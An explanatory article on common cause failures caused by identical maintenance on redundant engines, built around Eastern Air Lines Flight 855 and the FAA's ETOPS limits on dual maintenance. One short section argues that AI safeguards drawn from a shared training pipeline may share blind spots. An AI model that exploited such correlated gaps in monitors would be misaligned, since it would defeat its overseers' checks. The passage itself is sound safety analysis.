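# Identical maintenance on redundant engines as a common cause of failure

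## Why aircraft carry spare engines, and how one job can defeat them

On 5 May 1983, all three engines of Eastern Air Lines Flight 855, a Lockheed L-1011 flying from Miami to Nassau, lost their oil over the sea. Mechanics had serviced all three in a single night, and the same rubber seals were missing from each.

An airliner carries more engines than it needs to stay in the air, so that its crew can lose one and still reach an airport. This works only if whatever stops one engine doesn't also stop the others. Maintenance can cause several engines to fail, because airlines often do the same job on every engine during one visit, and a mechanic who makes a mistake on the first may well repeat it on the next. Regulators call such work dual maintenance and restrict it on twin-engine aircraft that fly far from airports. Nuclear engineers have studied the same weakness in the backup systems of power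 plants. It can arise wherever people rely on several copies of a protective device, including the safety measures that developers build around AI systems.

### Redundancy and independence

Redundancy means having more units than the task needs, so that the system survives the loss of one. The L-1011 had three engines and was nearly as safe on two, according to the *Eastern L-1011 Flight 855 Accident Report* (1984) by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air accidents in the United States. At 3,900 feet, the plane could hold level flight on one engine.

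How much safety the extra engines add depends on whether their failures are independent, meaning that one failure doesn't change the probability of another. The probability that independent failures happen together is the product of their separate probabilities. If each of three engines fails on one flight in 10,000, a given pair fails together on one flight in 100 million, and all three fail together on one flight in a trillion. A fleet making 100,000 flights a day would have a triple failure about once every 27,000 years on average.

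One in 10,000 is a realistic figure for a modern engine on a long flight. Aviation counts such failures as in-flight shutdowns. US regulations, as reproduced in PilotsCafe's *In-flight shutdown (IFSD)*, define these as cases where an engine ceases to function and shuts down while the aircraft is airborne, whatever the cause. This includes flameouts and precautionary shutdowns by the crew, but not an engine that relights itself at once. The in-flight shutdown rate is the number of shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration, FAA (2007), rates had by then improved to 0.01 or lower. A rate of 0.01 is one shutdown in 100,000 engine-hours, or one in 10,000 for each engine on a ten-hour flight.

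The engines of 1983 were less reliable, but three independent failures on one flight were still very unlikely. Rolls-Royce, which built the L-1011's RB211 engines, put Eastern's shutdown rate for 1982 at 0.27 per 1,000 hours. On a flight of 37 minutes, the scheduled time to Nassau, each engine would have about one chance in 6,000 of stopping. If failures were independent, the chance of all three stopping would be about one in 200 billion. The captain of Flight 855 later put the odds of losing the oil in all three at "one in millions I would think", a much higher probability than independence would give. The Rolls-Royce figure excluded shutdowns caused by the part at fault on his aircraft.

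The flaw lies in the multiplication. For any three events, independent or not, the rule is:

P(all three fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails, given that the first has) × P(third fails, given that both others have)

We can multiply one in 10,000 by itself for each engine only if the engines fail independently. If the first engine has lost its oil because a mechanic fitted a part without seals, and the other two were serviced the same way on the same night, the probability that each of them will also fail is close to one.

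Suppose that before one flight in a million, somebody makes the same disabling error on all three engines. The chance of losing all three is then about one in a million, because the chance of three independent failures, one in a trillion, adds almost nothing. Making each engine ten times as reliable would cut the chance of three independent failures a thousandfold but barely change the total. A fourth engine would not help either if the same person serviced it in the same way.

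A four-engine British Aerospace BAe 146 of the Royal Air Force began leaking oil from all its engines soon after take-off on a training flight. Flight Safety Foundation's *Simultaneous Engine Maintenance Increases Operating Risks* (1999), which discusses the case alongside Flight 855, reports that one person had fitted the same kind of part, without its seals, to all four engines during one shift. The crew shut down one engine straight away, a second on the final approach and a third during the landing roll.

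### Common cause failure, cascade and coincidence

Engineers call this a common cause failure, meaning that two or more redundant units fail from one shared cause. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) similarly describes it as "multiple failures of components from shared root causes". But according to *On the definition of common-cause failures*, a technical note in the journal *Nuclear Safety*, the term has no standard definition, even though such failures have occurred in virtually all complex systems that depend on redundancy.

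The University of Idaho's *Common cause failures* notes that redundant units are usually identical, and its list of typical common causes includes vibration, temperature, miscalibration and improper maintenance. Identical engines take the same parts and procedures, so mechanics can make the same mistake on all of them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which reviewed 15 years of event reports from power reactors, warned that common causes can be a major source of failure in highly redundant systems. As the arithmetic above shows, each added unit makes it less likely that all the units will fail independently, so with enough units, nearly all the remaining risk comes from shared causes.

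Engines can also fail together for reasons other than a maintenance error. The FAA describes two twin-engine airliners that landed without power, one in 1983 after taking on too little fuel and the other in 2001 after a leak that its crew did not know about. The engines themselves were not at fault, but they shared a fuel supply that ran out. A shared cause can also affect only some of an aircraft's engines. The Flight Safety Foundation collected cases from Boeing that include a four-engine 747 that approached Rome with two engines shut down for lack of oil, after somebody had fitted the oil filters on both incorrectly.

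Common cause failure is easy to confuse with a cascade, in which one unit's failure breaks the next. An engine can start a cascade by bursting and throwing fragments into its neighbour, or by failing and forcing the crew to run the others so hard that one overheats. Both differ from coincidence, in which unrelated faults affect two engines on the same flight, such as a bird strike on one and a cracked fuel pipe on the other. Multiplying the engines' individual failure probabilities gives the chance of a coincidence, but not of a cascade or a common cause failure.

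Timing is a poor guide to whether engines failed in a cascade or from a common cause. A more useful test is whether the second engine would have failed if the first had stayed healthy. In a cascade, it would not have. The crew of Flight 855 shut down the No. 2 engine at about 9:15, No. 3 stopped at 9:28, and No. 1 stopped at 9:33. Those times alone could suggest a cascade, but the second engine would have failed anyway because each engine was leaking oil through its own unsealed fitting. The NTSB found less oil left in No. 2 than in the two engines that had failed, and concluded that No. 2 would also have failed had it run much longer.

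Real accidents can mix these types of failure a little. After losing the No. 2 engine, the crew turned back and climbed. Investigators considered whether the higher power setting had made the other engines lose oil faster, but could not determine whether it had. If it did, the first failure hastened the others but did not cause them.

Each type of multiple-engine failure needs a different remedy. Shielding between engines stops flying fragments but doesn't help when seals are missing. Better engines make it less likely that two will fail independently at the same time. An airline guarding against a common cause must make the engines' maintenance histories differ or find the shared fault before takeoff.

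### Oil, chip detectors and motoring

A jet engine's shafts spin on ball and roller bearings close to its hottest parts, and these bearings need circulating oil to keep working. According to the FAA's handbook for mechanics, a pump sends oil from a tank to nozzles that spray it onto the bearings. The oil lubricates, cleans and cools them; air from the compressor alone cannot cool the turbine bearings enough. Other pumps return the oil to the tank, and as it circulates it transfers its heat to the fuel or to outside air.

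An engine that loses its oil keeps running for a while as its bearings heat up. In two of Flight 855's engines, the bearings nearly melted and no longer held the rotating parts in position, so the gears that drove the fuel pump moved apart. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation(s) A-84-8 and -9* (1984), a letter to the FAA, attributes the stoppage of both engines to the interruption of their fuel pumps. This chain of breakages happened separately inside each engine and did not spread from one to the other.

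Damaged bearings and gears shed metal particles into the oil, so mechanics can catch trouble early by checking for them. A master chip detector is a magnetic plug whose tip sits in the oil line and collects these particles. Mechanics remove it regularly and inspect what has stuck to it. From September 1981, Eastern did this about every 22 flight-hours, roughly four times as often as before. The more frequent checks also meant about four times as many chances to install the plug incorrectly.

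The plug passes through the wall of a pressurised system, so it needs seals. On the RB211 these were two O-rings, rubber rings that a mechanic stretches over the probe and fits into two grooves. One ring is enough to hold the oil and the other is a backup, but a mechanic who leaves off both omits the seal and its backup in the same job.

The omission is dangerous because of a valve in the oil line, which the plug pushes open as it goes in. If a mechanic forgets the plug altogether, the valve stays closed and oil only seeps past it; the NTSB estimated that such an engine could run for about five hours before its low-pressure warning came on. A plug without O-rings is much worse, because it holds the valve open and lets oil escape around the plug. Engines 1 and 3 on Flight 855 each lost about 15 quarts (14 litres) in 33 to 37 minutes.

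A simple way to look for such a leak on the ground is to motor the engine, which means turning it with its starter, without fuel or ignition. This moves oil through the engine and raises the oil pressure, so oil should appear at a badly sealed joint. The check works only if the starter runs long enough for the oil to get there.

### Twin-engine aircraft and ETOPS

Regulators long judged how far an aircraft could safely fly from an airport by its number of engines. FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS and Polar Operations)* (2008) traces the practice to 1936, when operators of aircraft with two piston engines had to show that there were landing fields at least every 100 miles along the route. A 1953 rule kept aircraft with two or three engines within 60 minutes' flying time of an adequate airport, at the speed they could maintain with one engine out. Regulators exempted three-engine aircraft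 in 1964 but not two-engine aircraft, because they did not trust the engines of the time enough to let an aircraft fly for hours on its last one.

As engines improved, regulators let twins fly further from an airport. ETOPS, now short for extended operations, refers both to flights beyond a set flying time from a usable airport and to the rules that govern them. The FAA allowed twins 75 minutes in the Caribbean in 1977, 120 minutes in 1985 and 180 minutes in 1988. For the two longer limits, the aircraft and engine type had to show a low shutdown rate, about 0.05 per 1,000 engine-hours for 120 minutes and 0.02 for 180. The airline needed a year's experience with the type and a stricter maintenance programme, which included procedures for dual maintenance. Twins made fewer than 1,000 ETOPS flights a month worldwide in 1985 and more than 1,000 a day by 2004.

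At a shutdown rate of 0.02, an engine has about one chance in 17,000 of stopping during a three-hour diversion. That is reassuring to a crew who have just lost the other engine only if the two engines fail independently. The shutdown rate doesn't show whether they do, because it counts two shutdowns on one flight the same as two on different flights. An airline could meet the target and still service its aircraft in a way that exposes both engines to the same mistake, so a limit on shared work is needed as well as a limit on the rate.

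### The same question about AI safeguards

An AI safeguard is a measure for preventing or catching harmful behaviour by an AI system. It may be training that leads a model to refuse dangerous requests, a classifier (a model that sorts text into acceptable and unacceptable) or a monitor that checks what the system does. A developer who uses three safeguards has redundancy and may apply the same multiplication. If each safeguard misses one harmful request in 100, and the misses are independent, one in a million gets past all three. But the misses may not be independent, because the safeguards may share much of their development. Developers can make several specialised models by further training one general model, the base model. They may also use a single training pipeline, which is the sequence of data, base model, reward signals (the scores that training pushes a model to raise), code and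 tests that produces an AI model. If the shared data contain no examples of some kind of harmful request, every safeguard from that pipeline may fail to recognise it. In the worst case, all three miss exactly the same requests, and one in 100 gets through, as with a single safeguard.

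## How one night's servicing disabled three engines

On Flight 855, the shared cause was a routine check of the engine oil, which two mechanics carried out a few hours before take-off.

### The servicing

The aircraft arrived in Miami on 4 May 1983 and stayed overnight at Eastern's terminal. A foreman on the night shift gave two licensed mechanics work card 7204, the airline's instruction sheet for changing the master chip detectors. The NTSB later judged the card concise and easy to understand. It required a mechanic to put new O-ring seals on each detector, install the detector, motor the engine and look for leaks, and to sign for each step after completing it.

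At about 1:30 in the morning, one of the mechanics went to the cabinet in the foreman's office to collect three detectors. Both men testified that detectors from the office had always had seals on them. The cabinet was empty, so he drew three from the stockroom, which he had never done before for this job. None of these had seals on them, but each came in a sealed, semi-transparent plastic packet with a tag marking it as serviceable.

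He gave one packet to his colleague and kept the other two. Mechanics usually split the job this way because they could reach engines 1 and 3 from the ground but needed a lift to reach engine 2, in the tail.

The first mechanic drove out to the aircraft on a tug and used the tug's headlights to light the oil service door of engine 1. He had to reach four to six inches (10 to 15 cm) inside the door and could not hold the detector and see it at the same time, so he changed it by feel, as he usually did. He then did the same on engine 3. He told investigators that once a detector was in the engine, he could not feel whether it had seals.

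The second mechanic used a lift truck to reach engine 2. The detector was directly above his head, so he removed it with one hand while holding a rag in the other to catch the dripping oil. He then installed the new detector, which he had left on a ledge in the engine's casing, and put the old one in the empty packet. He did not check the new one for seals either, although he acknowledged that this was his responsibility.

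The first mechanic went to the cockpit and motored each engine for about 10 seconds, roughly half the time a leak needed to show. No oil appeared at any of the detectors. One of the two men signed for every step on the card, including the new seals, and the card went back to the foreman. Eastern had an inspector check a mechanic's work only on tasks it had marked for inspection. In the morning, the flight engineer walked round the aircraft and saw no leaks.

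TIME's *Unsealed Fate* (1983) priced each seal at about 10 cents and called the flight a "30¢ nightmare". The magazine counted one missing seal per engine, but six were missing in all.

### Why two mechanics made the same mistake

At Eastern, one mechanic serviced two of the engines and another serviced the third, and both installed detectors without seals. Some retellings give the whole job to one person. *Re* (Falke, 1996), a newsgroup post by a test engineer at the engine maker Pratt & Whitney, described a single mechanic making the mistake on all three engines. That version might wrongly suggest that having somebody else service one of the engines would have been a sufficient precaution.

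Assigning a second mechanic to another engine helps if the danger is a personal lapse, such as dropping a seal or losing track of a step after an interruption, because one mechanic's lapse does not make a colleague's more likely. On this night, however, both men believed that somebody had already fitted the seals.

The mechanics knew that the card required new seals, but they thought that either the day shift or the technical field representative, who examined the used detectors for metal, was fitting them. Every detector they collected with its seals in place reinforced this belief. According to the NTSB, it had become normal for mechanics to sign for this step without doing it. The manager of aircraft maintenance in Miami believed that the day shift fitted the seals and then put the detectors in the cabinet. The general foreman of the night shift did not know who fitted them and could not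 name any mechanic who routinely did.

Eastern's written procedure would have worked with detectors from any source, but its actual practice worked only with detectors from the cabinet, because an unknown person normally fitted the seals to those. When the cabinet was empty, nobody fitted the seals, and neither mechanic had a reason to notice.

The reason the stockroom kept detectors without seals is less certain. Falke suggested that the stockroom stored the two separately because the rubber seals deteriorate with age and the metal plugs do not, and that staff later began assembling them in advance to save time. This explanation is plausible, but the NTSB report does not give it, and Falke named no source.

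The packaging misled both men in the same way. The second mechanic testified that with a serviceable tag attached, "the part is ready to be placed into service". He added that when a part from the stockroom needed seals, they almost always came in the same container. A packet with no loose seals could therefore suggest that the seals were already on the detector.

The NTSB also mentioned the poor light and the need to work by feel. These conditions may help explain the mistake on engines 1 and 3, but they explain less of what happened on engine 2. The second mechanic had a light inside the casing, although he needed a flashlight to see the parts clearly, and he handled the new detector before and after setting it on the ledge. He also held the old one, which presumably still had its seals. He had a better chance than his colleague of noticing the difference between detectors, but he was not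 looking for one.

Training did not correct the belief. In December 1981, after three aircraft had lost oil in flight, Eastern revised the card and issued a special training procedure with it. The airline posted the procedure on a bulletin board and kept it in binders at the general foreman's desk, but could not check who had read it, and neither mechanic had.

One man also did the final test on all three engines, by motoring them. Both men thought 10 seconds of motoring was long enough, so each would probably have stopped too soon even if he had tested his own work.

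The two mechanics thus used the same supply of parts, made the same assumption about the seals and considered the same test adequate. Once the first mechanic had left the stockroom with three detectors that had no seals, engine 2 was almost as likely to fly without seals as engine 3, even though different mechanics serviced the two engines.

### How a more frequent check added to the danger

Rolls-Royce originally set the interval for the detector check at 250 flight-hours, but Eastern was checking about every 90. In 1981, RB211 engines had a series of problems, some of which led to failures in flight. Rolls-Royce met with the airlines and the FAA, and in September recommended an interval of about 25 hours. Eastern adopted 22 hours, although an aircraft that did not spend the night at one of five equipped stations could go up to 40 hours.

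For each L-1011, the change from 90 hours to 22 meant that mechanics installed about 136 detectors in every 1,000 flight-hours instead of 33.

Familiarity with the job may also have made a mistake more likely at each installation. The NTSB listed the job's frequency and ease among the influences on the two mechanics, and warned that routine can make people stop paying attention. Eastern estimated that each mechanic had changed more than 100 detectors. It also estimated that its staff had changed more than 100,000 since October 1981, which is hard to believe. Eastern had 28 L-1011s, according to TIME, and changing all three detectors on each of them every night until the accident would have taken fewer than 50,000. Even a fraction of that number would have made the work very familiar.

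Eastern's rule on seals created another opportunity for error, because someone had to fit new ones at every check. The NTSB found that three other US operators of the same engine replaced seals only when necessary. A mechanic who refits a detector with sound seals still on it cannot forget to fit them.

Eastern shortened the interval to catch engine damage earlier, since metal on a detector is a sign of damage inside that engine. An L-1011 could survive the loss of one engine. But mechanics changed the detectors on all three engines during the same visit, so a mistake in that work could disable all three, and they now did this work four times as often.

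The shorter interval was not necessarily wrong. The other three airlines also did the check every 25 hours or less, and two of them had never had an engine shutdown related to the detectors. More frequent checks gave the weaknesses in how Eastern did the job more chances to cause a shutdown.

### The flight

The NTSB reconstructed the flight from recorded data and the crew's accounts.

| Time on 5 May 1983 | Event |
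|---|---|
| 08:56 | Flight 855 leaves Miami with 162 passengers and 10 crew |
| 09:08 | The aircraft levels off at 23,000 feet |
| 09:15 | The low oil pressure light for engine 2 comes on; the crew shut the engine down and turn back |
| 09:23 | The crew report that all three oil gauges read zero |
| 09:28:20 | Engine 3 stops at 16,000 feet, about 80 miles from Miami |
| 09:33:20 | Engine 1 stops at about 12,000 feet |
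| 09:38:18 | Engine 2 restarts at 4,000 feet, about 22 miles from Miami |
| 09:46 | The aircraft lands in Miami with all 172 people unhurt |

During the climb, each oil gauge showed about 18 quarts of a possible 21. When the warning light came on, engine 2 was down to 8 quarts, and its oil pressure was fluctuating between 15 and 25 pounds per square inch, below the required minimum of 30. Engines 1 and 3 still showed about 15 quarts and normal pressure. The flight engineer was used to readings that drifted by up to 3 quarts, so the drop on those two engines did not worry him. He had not looked at the gauges for about five minutes because he was preparing for the landing in Nassau.

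The aircraft was then about 50 miles from Nassau and 110 from Miami. The captain chose Miami because Nassau had poor weather, no radar and a slower aircraft ahead of him in the queue to land. The NTSB considered the decision appropriate given what he knew, since the other two engines were running normally. If he had known that all three engines had the same fault, the shorter distance to Nassau would have counted for much more. Flight 855 might have reached Nassau before the other engines failed, but investigators could not determine this because they did not know the rate of oil loss or the time needed to land there.

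On the way back, the warning lights for engines 3 and 1 came on too. The crew suspected that the instruments were faulty, because they thought it almost impossible for three engines to lose their oil at once. They were still investigating when engine 3 stopped.

The aircraft lost about 600 feet a minute with one engine running and about 1,600 with none. At the faster rate, the crew had seven or eight minutes to fall from 12,000 feet to the sea. They could still steer because the captain had started the auxiliary power unit, a small separate engine that supplied electricity and hydraulic pressure. The flight engineer announced that ditching was imminent, and the flight attendants told the passengers, already in life jackets, to brace for impact.

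The crew had tried to restart engine 2 before engine 1 failed. They tried it again, then engines 3 and 1, and then returned to engine 2, which started on the third attempt. At the rate the aircraft was sinking, they had about two and a half minutes left. They stopped the descent at about 3,000 feet. After the landing, fire broke out in engine 1 and smoke came from engine 3. Engine 2 did not give enough power to taxi, so ground staff towed the aircraft to the gate.

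### What the loss of oil did to the engines

The damage that cut off the fuel pumps began in the high-pressure location bearing, which holds the fastest-turning part of an RB211 in position along the engine. Without oil, the bearing's steel balls began to slide as well as roll. They developed flat patches, metal from them fused to the rings they ran in, and the compressor rotor moved backwards.

This movement misaligned a pair of bevel (angled) gears that carried power from the rotor to the external gearbox, where the fuel pump was mounted. The tips of the gears' teeth ground together and then lost contact, so the pump stopped and the flame went out for lack of fuel.

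The two failed engines stopped because their fuel pumps lost their drive, before the bearings seized. Investigators found the high-pressure bearings in both engines locked solid, but the NTSB concluded that this happened afterwards, when the engines cooled and the nearly molten metal hardened. The bearings would have seized eventually if the engines had kept running. *Aircraft Accidents and Lessons Unlearned XXIX* differs from the NTSB in describing engine 1 as flaming out with its bearings seized.

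This did not happen to engine 2 because the crew shut it down at the first warning. Heat had discoloured some of its bearings, and some of the cages that keep the bearing parts evenly spaced had begun to rub. But the bearings had kept their shape and the gears were still in mesh, so the fuel pump could work when the crew restarted the engine. After the accident, investigators serviced the engine and ran it up to take-off power.

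Engine 2 had little running time left. Engine 3 ran for about 32 minutes after departure and engine 1 for about 37. Engine 2 ran for 27 minutes in all, 19 before the crew shut it down and 8 after they restarted it. Investigators drained only 3 quarts of oil from its tank and external gearbox, compared with 5 from each of the engines that had failed.

The crew also benefited from engine 2 running low on oil first. Its warning came about eight minutes before the crew reported zero oil on all three engines, early enough for them to shut it down with its bearings intact. The NTSB did not test the leak rates or explain why engine 2 was first. If all three had leaked at the same rate, the warnings would have arrived together, and the crew, who already doubted their instruments, would probably have kept all three engines running until they failed, leaving no usable engine to restart.

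### The probable cause

The NTSB classed the event as an accident, although nobody was hurt. Under current US rules in eCFR's *§ 830.2 Definitions*, an event in flight is an accident if it causes death, serious injury or substantial damage to the aircraft. Damage confined to one engine does not count as substantial. This wording dates from after 1983, but Flight 855 would meet the definition because two engines failed with heavy damage.

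The NTSB's finding of probable cause was that the missing seals led to the loss of oil and the damage to the engines. It attributed the missing seals to Eastern's mechanics, who did not follow the installation procedure, their supervisors, who repeatedly failed to make them follow it, and the airline's management, which did not properly assess the significance of similar earlier events or take effective action. The NTSB also cited the FAA's maintenance inspectors as a contributing factor, because they too misjudged the earlier events and did not use their powers to stop them recurring.

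The investigators accused the two mechanics of "unprofessional work habits" and held that the circumstances did not excuse them. Looking at each detector before installing it would have prevented the accident. However, the general foreman knew of nobody who routinely fitted seals, which suggests that two other mechanics on the night shift would probably have made the same mistake with the same packets.

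The supervisors' part in the accident is therefore important. The general foreman knew of some earlier oil losses and had written a memorandum about the problem two months before, but he did not find out how his mechanics were doing the job. His superiors at Eastern had seen 12 such incidents in 20 months and had blamed each on an individual mechanic. The NTSB pointed out that they could instead have rewritten the card to match how mechanics actually worked, which would at least have given everybody one approved procedure.

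The FAA had approved the revised card and agreed with Eastern's view that individuals were to blame. The NTSB wrote to the FAA that the principal inspector for Eastern did not know whether any FAA inspector had watched a mechanic change a detector to see if the new procedure and retraining were working.

Aviation Lessons Unlearned argues that the root cause was a complacent culture at Eastern's Miami maintenance base, and that the NTSB should have examined it as the root cause. The habit of signing for seals that somebody else had fitted supports part of this argument. But 5 of the 12 earlier incidents followed work at Atlanta, New York or Boston, so the trouble with the detectors was not confined to Miami.

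## Deciding which jobs may not be done together

Eastern's mechanics routinely changed the chip detectors on all three engines of an L-1011 in one night. A US airline may no longer plan the work that way on a twin-engine aircraft used for ETOPS. To apply this rule, the airline has to decide which jobs are so alike that one mistake could affect them all.

### What the rule forbids

The rule is paragraph (c) of section 121.374, headed "Limitations on dual maintenance", in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Continuous airworthiness maintenance program (CAMP) for two-engine ETOPS*. It bars an airline from carrying out dual maintenance, planned or unplanned, on the same or a substantially similar ETOPS significant system in a single visit, if improper work could make such a system fail. That amounts to three tests:

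- The jobs fall in the same maintenance visit.
- They concern the same system on each side of the aircraft, or substantially similar ones.
- A mistake in them could cause a failure.

If a pair of jobs does not meet all three, the airline may do them together.

An ETOPS significant system is one whose failure could endanger an extended flight or its diversion. The engines are the obvious example, but these systems can also include air conditioning. The ban covers only the systems that the airline has listed in its ETOPS maintenance document. FedEx, KLM and the International Air Transport Association (IATA), which represents airlines, wanted manufacturers to supply the list and the FAA to approve it. The FAA thought this impractical at the time and told each airline to draw up its own list with the manufacturers and its local FAA office.

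The rule first forbids doing the same maintenance on both engines in one visit, whoever does the work. An airline that could have put the two jobs in separate visits does not comply by sending two technicians. Only when the airline cannot avoid dual maintenance does the rule allow it, with a test afterwards and either a different technician for each system or one technician under direct supervision. A common summary, that the same technician may never work on both engines, omits both the ban on combined visits and the exception for supervised work. Flight 855 shows why the rule puts separate visits first, since two mechanics shared that job and both left off the seals.

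Much then depends on what an airline can claim it could not avoid. In the explanation it published with the rule in January 2007, the FAA said airlines should package routine tasks so that they never schedule dual maintenance in one visit. Its 2008 advisory circular, which describes one acceptable way to comply, is less strict. There the FAA accepts that an aircraft may arrive with faults in both engines' oil systems, and that in heavy maintenance, the long overhauls in a hangar, spreading jobs over different visits is "not always possible or feasible". It asks airlines to minimise dual maintenance wherever they can. Because overhauls are planned long in advance, this concession covers much more than unexpected faults. The main check on an airline that stretches it is the local FAA office, which must approve the airline's ETOPS maintenance document.

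### "Same" and "substantially similar"

The rule does not explain its two key terms, so airlines rely on the circular. There, the FAA describes maintenance on the "same" system as work on the same element of identical but separate systems. Its examples are:

- removing both engines' oil filters;
- removing or replacing both engines' chip detectors;
- working on both air cycle machines, which cool the cabin air, while the aircraft is being turned round between flights.

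Dual maintenance includes removing parts as well as replacing them. A mechanic who takes out both detectors, inspects them and puts the same ones back has done dual maintenance, because he has opened and closed the oil system on both engines.

"Substantially similar" covers work on engine-driven components on both engines, even when the components differ. The FAA's example is replacing the generator on engine 1 and the engine-driven pump on engine 2. Both components attach to a gearbox that the engine turns, and a mechanic who seals either joint badly could let oil out. This shared risk would explain why the FAA pairs them, though the circular does not give this reason.

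The boundary of dual maintenance is not sharp. The FAA's examples of dual maintenance that an airline may be unable to avoid include replacing a generator on one engine and correcting an oil system fault on the other. Many oil system repairs involve no engine-driven component, so this example is broader than the definition. In a doubtful case, a planner can ask whether the same mistake, such as omitting a seal or leaving a fastener loose, could stop both engines.

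The table applies the three tests to six jobs on a twin-engine ETOPS aircraft whose engines and their accessories are on the airline's list.

| Job | Does the ban apply? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Removing, inspecting and refitting the chip detectors on both engines in one visit | Yes | The element is the same on both engines, and a missing seal could drain either |
| Changing the oil filter on engine 1 tonight and on engine 2 at a later visit | No | The visits are separate |
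| Replacing the generator on engine 1 and the engine-driven pump on engine 2 in one visit | Yes | The systems are substantially similar |
| Replacing the generator and the pump on engine 1 in one visit | No | Nobody works on engine 2 |
| Touching up the paint on both engines' outer covers in one visit | No | A mistake would not stop an engine |
| Topping up the oil in both engines in one visit | No | The FAA does not count this as maintenance |

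The circular gives the answers for the chip detectors, the generator and pump on different engines, and the oil. The others follow from the wording of the rule. Replacing both the generator and the pump on engine 1 may be the job most likely to go wrong, since a mistake on either part could disable the engine. The rule allows it because the other engine would still be sound.

The ban does not cover topping up the oil, because the FAA classes it as servicing, even though one person often opens the oil systems of both engines within minutes. The FAA warns in the circular that airlines flying ETOPS have had engine shutdowns and diversions after servicing fluids improperly. It encourages them to have a different person service each engine, but recognises that many could not organise their work that way. It also recommends detailed instructions and on-the-job training. All of this is advice, so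 an airline can comply with the dual maintenance rule while letting one person service both engines, and that person could leave both oil caps loose.

The FAA dealt with the caps through design instead. The 2007 rules require the oil tank of a new engine type meant for ETOPS to hold its oil even if somebody fits the cap wrongly. European regulators and several airlines wanted this for all new engines, arguing that a badly fitted cap would probably cause trouble early in a flight, before the aircraft was far from an airport. The FAA replied that it had assessed the requirement only for ETOPS, where many such errors had affected more than one engine and landing sites were few. It also let existing twin-engine types qualify for flights up to 180 minutes from an airport without the new tank, so their safety still depends on the person who closes the cap.

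### From guidance to law

Limits on dual maintenance began as guidance for airlines seeking ETOPS approval, which the FAA granted case by case as an exception to the 60-minute limit. In June 2000, the agency asked an advisory committee to turn the guidance into regulations. A working group of more than 50 representatives of airlines, manufacturers, pilots' unions, regulators and accident victims' families spent two years on a draft, and the FAA published it largely unchanged in November 2003.

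The proposal illustrated dual maintenance with the kind of mistake that disabled Flight 855, and the FAA repeated the passage in *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007), a correction to the final rule. The passage describes dual maintenance as "repetition of maintenance errors on redundant systems" and gives the example of failing to install O-rings on oil or fuel components on several engines. It adds that routine tasks such as oil and fuel filter changes should never be scheduled on several engines together. The FAA's example of unavoidable dual maintenance was a pilot reporting a fault on one engine just as the other was due for scheduled work.

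The proposal described the error as one mechanic's repeated mistake and concluded that using two or more mechanics would reduce the risk. Flight 855 shows that this protects only against one person's lapse. Doing the jobs on separate visits, which the proposal also listed, would have protected that flight better, because mechanics on a later visit might have used detectors from the usual cabinet.

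The final rule appeared on 16 January 2007 with a drafting error. It barred an airline from working on "more than one ETOPS Significant System" in a single visit, even if the systems were different. The only exception was for unforeseen circumstances. The FAA acknowledged that, for planned work, an airline would have had to schedule a separate visit for every significant system.

The FAA corrected the text on 15 February 2007, the day the rule took effect. It inserted the words "the same or a substantially similar" and replaced the exception for an "unforeseen circumstance" with one for dual maintenance that the airline cannot avoid. The agency called the changes clarifications with no substantive effect. They restored what it had proposed in 2003, but they narrowed the ban a great deal compared with the January text. They also extended the exception to work that an airline can foresee but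 cannot separate, which makes the circular's allowance for heavy maintenance possible.

The corrected wording of paragraph (c) was unchanged in a copy of the Code of Federal Regulations checked for updates on 6 February 2026, although the FAA had amended other parts of the section as recently as March 2018. The FAA lists the 2008 circular as active. Its *Flight Standards Service* page for draft circulars, updated on 23 November 2026, listed four drafts open for comment, none of them on ETOPS.

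### The airlines' objections

To justify the rule, the FAA reported that it had recorded ten multiple-engine failures caused by maintenance errors since 1982. It called mistakes repeated during maintenance the greatest threat to long-range flights by twin-engine aircraft.

Ten events in about 25 years, or one every two and a half years, show that such failures recur. They do not give a rate per flight, because the FAA did not say how many flights there were. It also did not break the ten down by number of engines or separate errors made in a single visit from the rest. Flight 855, in 1983, falls within the period and fits the description, but events that a ban on combined visits would not have prevented might fit it too. The count is therefore only weak evidence of how much the rule reduces the danger, although it is good evidence that the danger exists.

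FedEx, KLM and IATA objected that the limits were unnecessary because maintenance programmes already contained them, for instance in the manufacturer's maintenance planning document, which sets out the tasks an aircraft type needs. The FAA agreed that an appendix to this document lists critical systems, but replied that the tasks there do not necessarily cover every ETOPS significant system. This is a sound reason to think the documents could leave gaps, although the FAA gave no example of a job they had missed.

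FedEx also argued that required inspections would catch any mistake. US airlines must name certain tasks as required inspection items, and a second person must inspect that work. The FAA accepted such an inspection as one way to check the work but did not consider it sufficient by itself. It also doubted that airlines would want to add all their ETOPS significant systems to their required inspection items.

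Flight 855 supports the FAA here. No inspector checked the detectors that night. To check the O-rings, an inspector would have had to watch the installation or take the detectors out again, because the O-rings sit on the part of the detector that goes inside the engine.

NetJets, which managed or operated about 500 business jets, complained that the rule would force it to provide more technicians and that the FAA had not counted the cost. The FAA wrote that it did not intend to require a certain number of mechanics per aircraft. Under the rule, an airline can use the same technician for each job if it does them at separate visits. It needs a second person only when it does the jobs at the same visit, although a small operator at a remote airport may have trouble finding one.

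Some of the industry was more willing to accept limits on dual maintenance. The National Business Aviation Association objected to a proposal to keep on-demand flights within 240 minutes of an airport, and offered to accept the maintenance limits if those flights could go farther. The FAA kept the 240-minute limit.

### Why three-engine aircraft fall outside

The working group wanted one set of ETOPS rules for all aircraft, regardless of how many engines they had. FlightGlobal's *Plans face criticism from all over world* reported that this was the most strongly opposed part of the proposal. Airbus, Singapore Airlines and the European and British regulators were among the opponents of the extra maintenance requirements for aircraft with three or four engines. Some critics pointed to 30 to 50 years of successful long-range flying without those requirements.

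The FAA conceded on maintenance, so section 121.374, including its limit on dual maintenance, covers only twin-engine aircraft. An airline that still flew the L-1011 could change all three chip detectors in one night without breaking this rule. The FAA did apply other ETOPS requirements, such as planning for diversion airports, to passenger aircraft with three or four engines that fly more than 180 minutes from an airport.

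The rule also leaves out short flights. Flight 855 was on a short route to the Bahamas and was never far from an airport. Even the 2003 proposal would not have covered it, because that proposal applied to three-engine aircraft only on routes more than 180 minutes from an airport. A twin used only on such short routes is also outside the rule, since ETOPS for twins begins at 60 minutes. The FAA wrote the limit to protect aircraft that would have a long way to fly on one engine, but Flight 855 lost all its engines on a short trip back to Miami.

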